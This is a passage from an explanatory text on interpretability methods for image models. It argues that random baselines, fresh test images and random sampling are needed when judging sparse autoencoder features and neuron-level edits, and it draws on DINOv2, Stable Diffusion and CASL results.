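The word "random" applies only loosely here, particularly to the soft-frozen version. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, its component perpendicular to that starting point has length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can set that component freely, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even with a fully frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature.

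The experiment shows that the usual scores hardly change when researchers prevent much of the learning that is supposed to produce the features. It doesn't show that trained sparse features are meaningless. A diffusion study that reports only such scores can't rule out the same problem. Versions with restricted learning require few enough resources to include as a routine comparison.

### Random comparisons in image models

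Olson and colleagues included a random baseline in one of their tests on DINOv2. This network turns photographs into lists of numbers and doesn't generate images. They tested whether sparse features correspond to natural groups of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

For each feature, researchers listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest category in a standard hierarchy of nouns that contains them all. The feature's *coverage* is the share of that category's classes on the list. If a category has four classes and a feature responds to three of them and nothing else, its coverage is 0.75. If the feature also responds to one unrelated class, such as teapots, the smallest category containing all the listed classes becomes so broad that coverage falls almost to zero.

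| Source | Candidates | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

Sparse features captured a category 80 times as often as random vectors, with the same number of candidates of each kind. This is good evidence that the autoencoder found something that random directions don't have, and the GAN labels lack such a comparison. But only 479 of the 491,520 sparse features, about one in a thousand, captured a category. A gallery of whales and warships would convey the advantage over chance but not how rare these features are.

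The researchers point out that the measure is also strict, because one stray class can ruin the score of an otherwise coherent feature. But a feature that responds to a single class automatically has a coverage of 1.

Their experiment with Stable Diffusion had no such baseline. They trained an autoencoder on the text encoder and kept only features that were active on nouns, adjectives or adverbs in image captions, about 10% of the total. For each one, they generated four images with and without steering, and a vision-language model chose keywords to describe the difference. The paper lists some randomly sampled keywords, including "bird", "neon" and "elderly", but these come only from the features that passed the filter.

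The researchers used CLIP to check the keywords on 100 combinations of prompt and attribute. Steered images had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the keyword added. The difference is statistically significant, but the table doesn't include the similarity between unsteered images and the longer prompt. If adding the keyword also raised the similarity for unsteered images by 0.012, steering would have contributed nothing to the gain. Steering along random directions would be another useful comparison. The researchers also report that many of the features in Stable Diffusion 3.5 were not meaningful.

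*CASL* provides a different kind of baseline by also calculating its ratio of target change to side effects for images reconstructed without any edit.

| Attribute | Reconstruction only | *CASL* edit |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.39 |

The edits clearly have more effect than reconstruction alone. Measuring each score against its baseline also reverses their ranking. "Young" scores higher than "blond hair", but its score is only 2.4 times its baseline, while the score for "blond hair" is more than 12 times its baseline. A reader who saw only the second column would probably conclude that the feature for youth was more precise.

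### What a working edit can confirm

Much of this criticism doesn't matter to people who want to edit pictures. Someone who wants a slider for smiles needs one direction that works, even if the other 511 are useless. Similarly, someone who wants to repair pictures can find artifact units with a quick search by eye, as long as switching those units off improves new pictures.

A stronger version of this defence is that an intervention can confirm that a unit has an effect, regardless of how researchers found it or how many others they tried first. If switching off 20 units removes trees from thousands of new images, and switching off 20 comparable units doesn't, then the first 20 help to produce trees, whether the researchers chose them by IoU, by variance or on a hunch.

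Researchers have to use new images to check the effect of a unit they've selected. Suppose none of a layer's 512 units affects trees, and each measurement has a random error of 1 percentage point. The unit that seems most effective will still appear to reduce trees by about 3 percentage points. Measuring that unit again on new images would reveal the error.

A confirmed effect supports the fairly narrow claim that changing these units or moving along this direction has this result in images of this kind. It doesn't show that the label describes everything the unit does, because researchers measure only the side effects they think to look for. It also doesn't show that the unit is a better control than some other direction in the same layer. For sparse features, it doesn't show that the dictionary matches how the network itself represents things, since in the language-model study, editing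 facts worked as well with partly random autoencoders as with trained ones.

Successful edits to hand-picked examples can't establish how much of a layer is interpretable, however many there are. To estimate that, researchers have to draw units or features at random and report on every one, though the sample needn't be large. If raters could make sense of 20 features out of 50 drawn at random from a dictionary of 64,000, the true share would probably lie between about 26% and 54%, which is a wide range but still an estimate of the whole dictionary.
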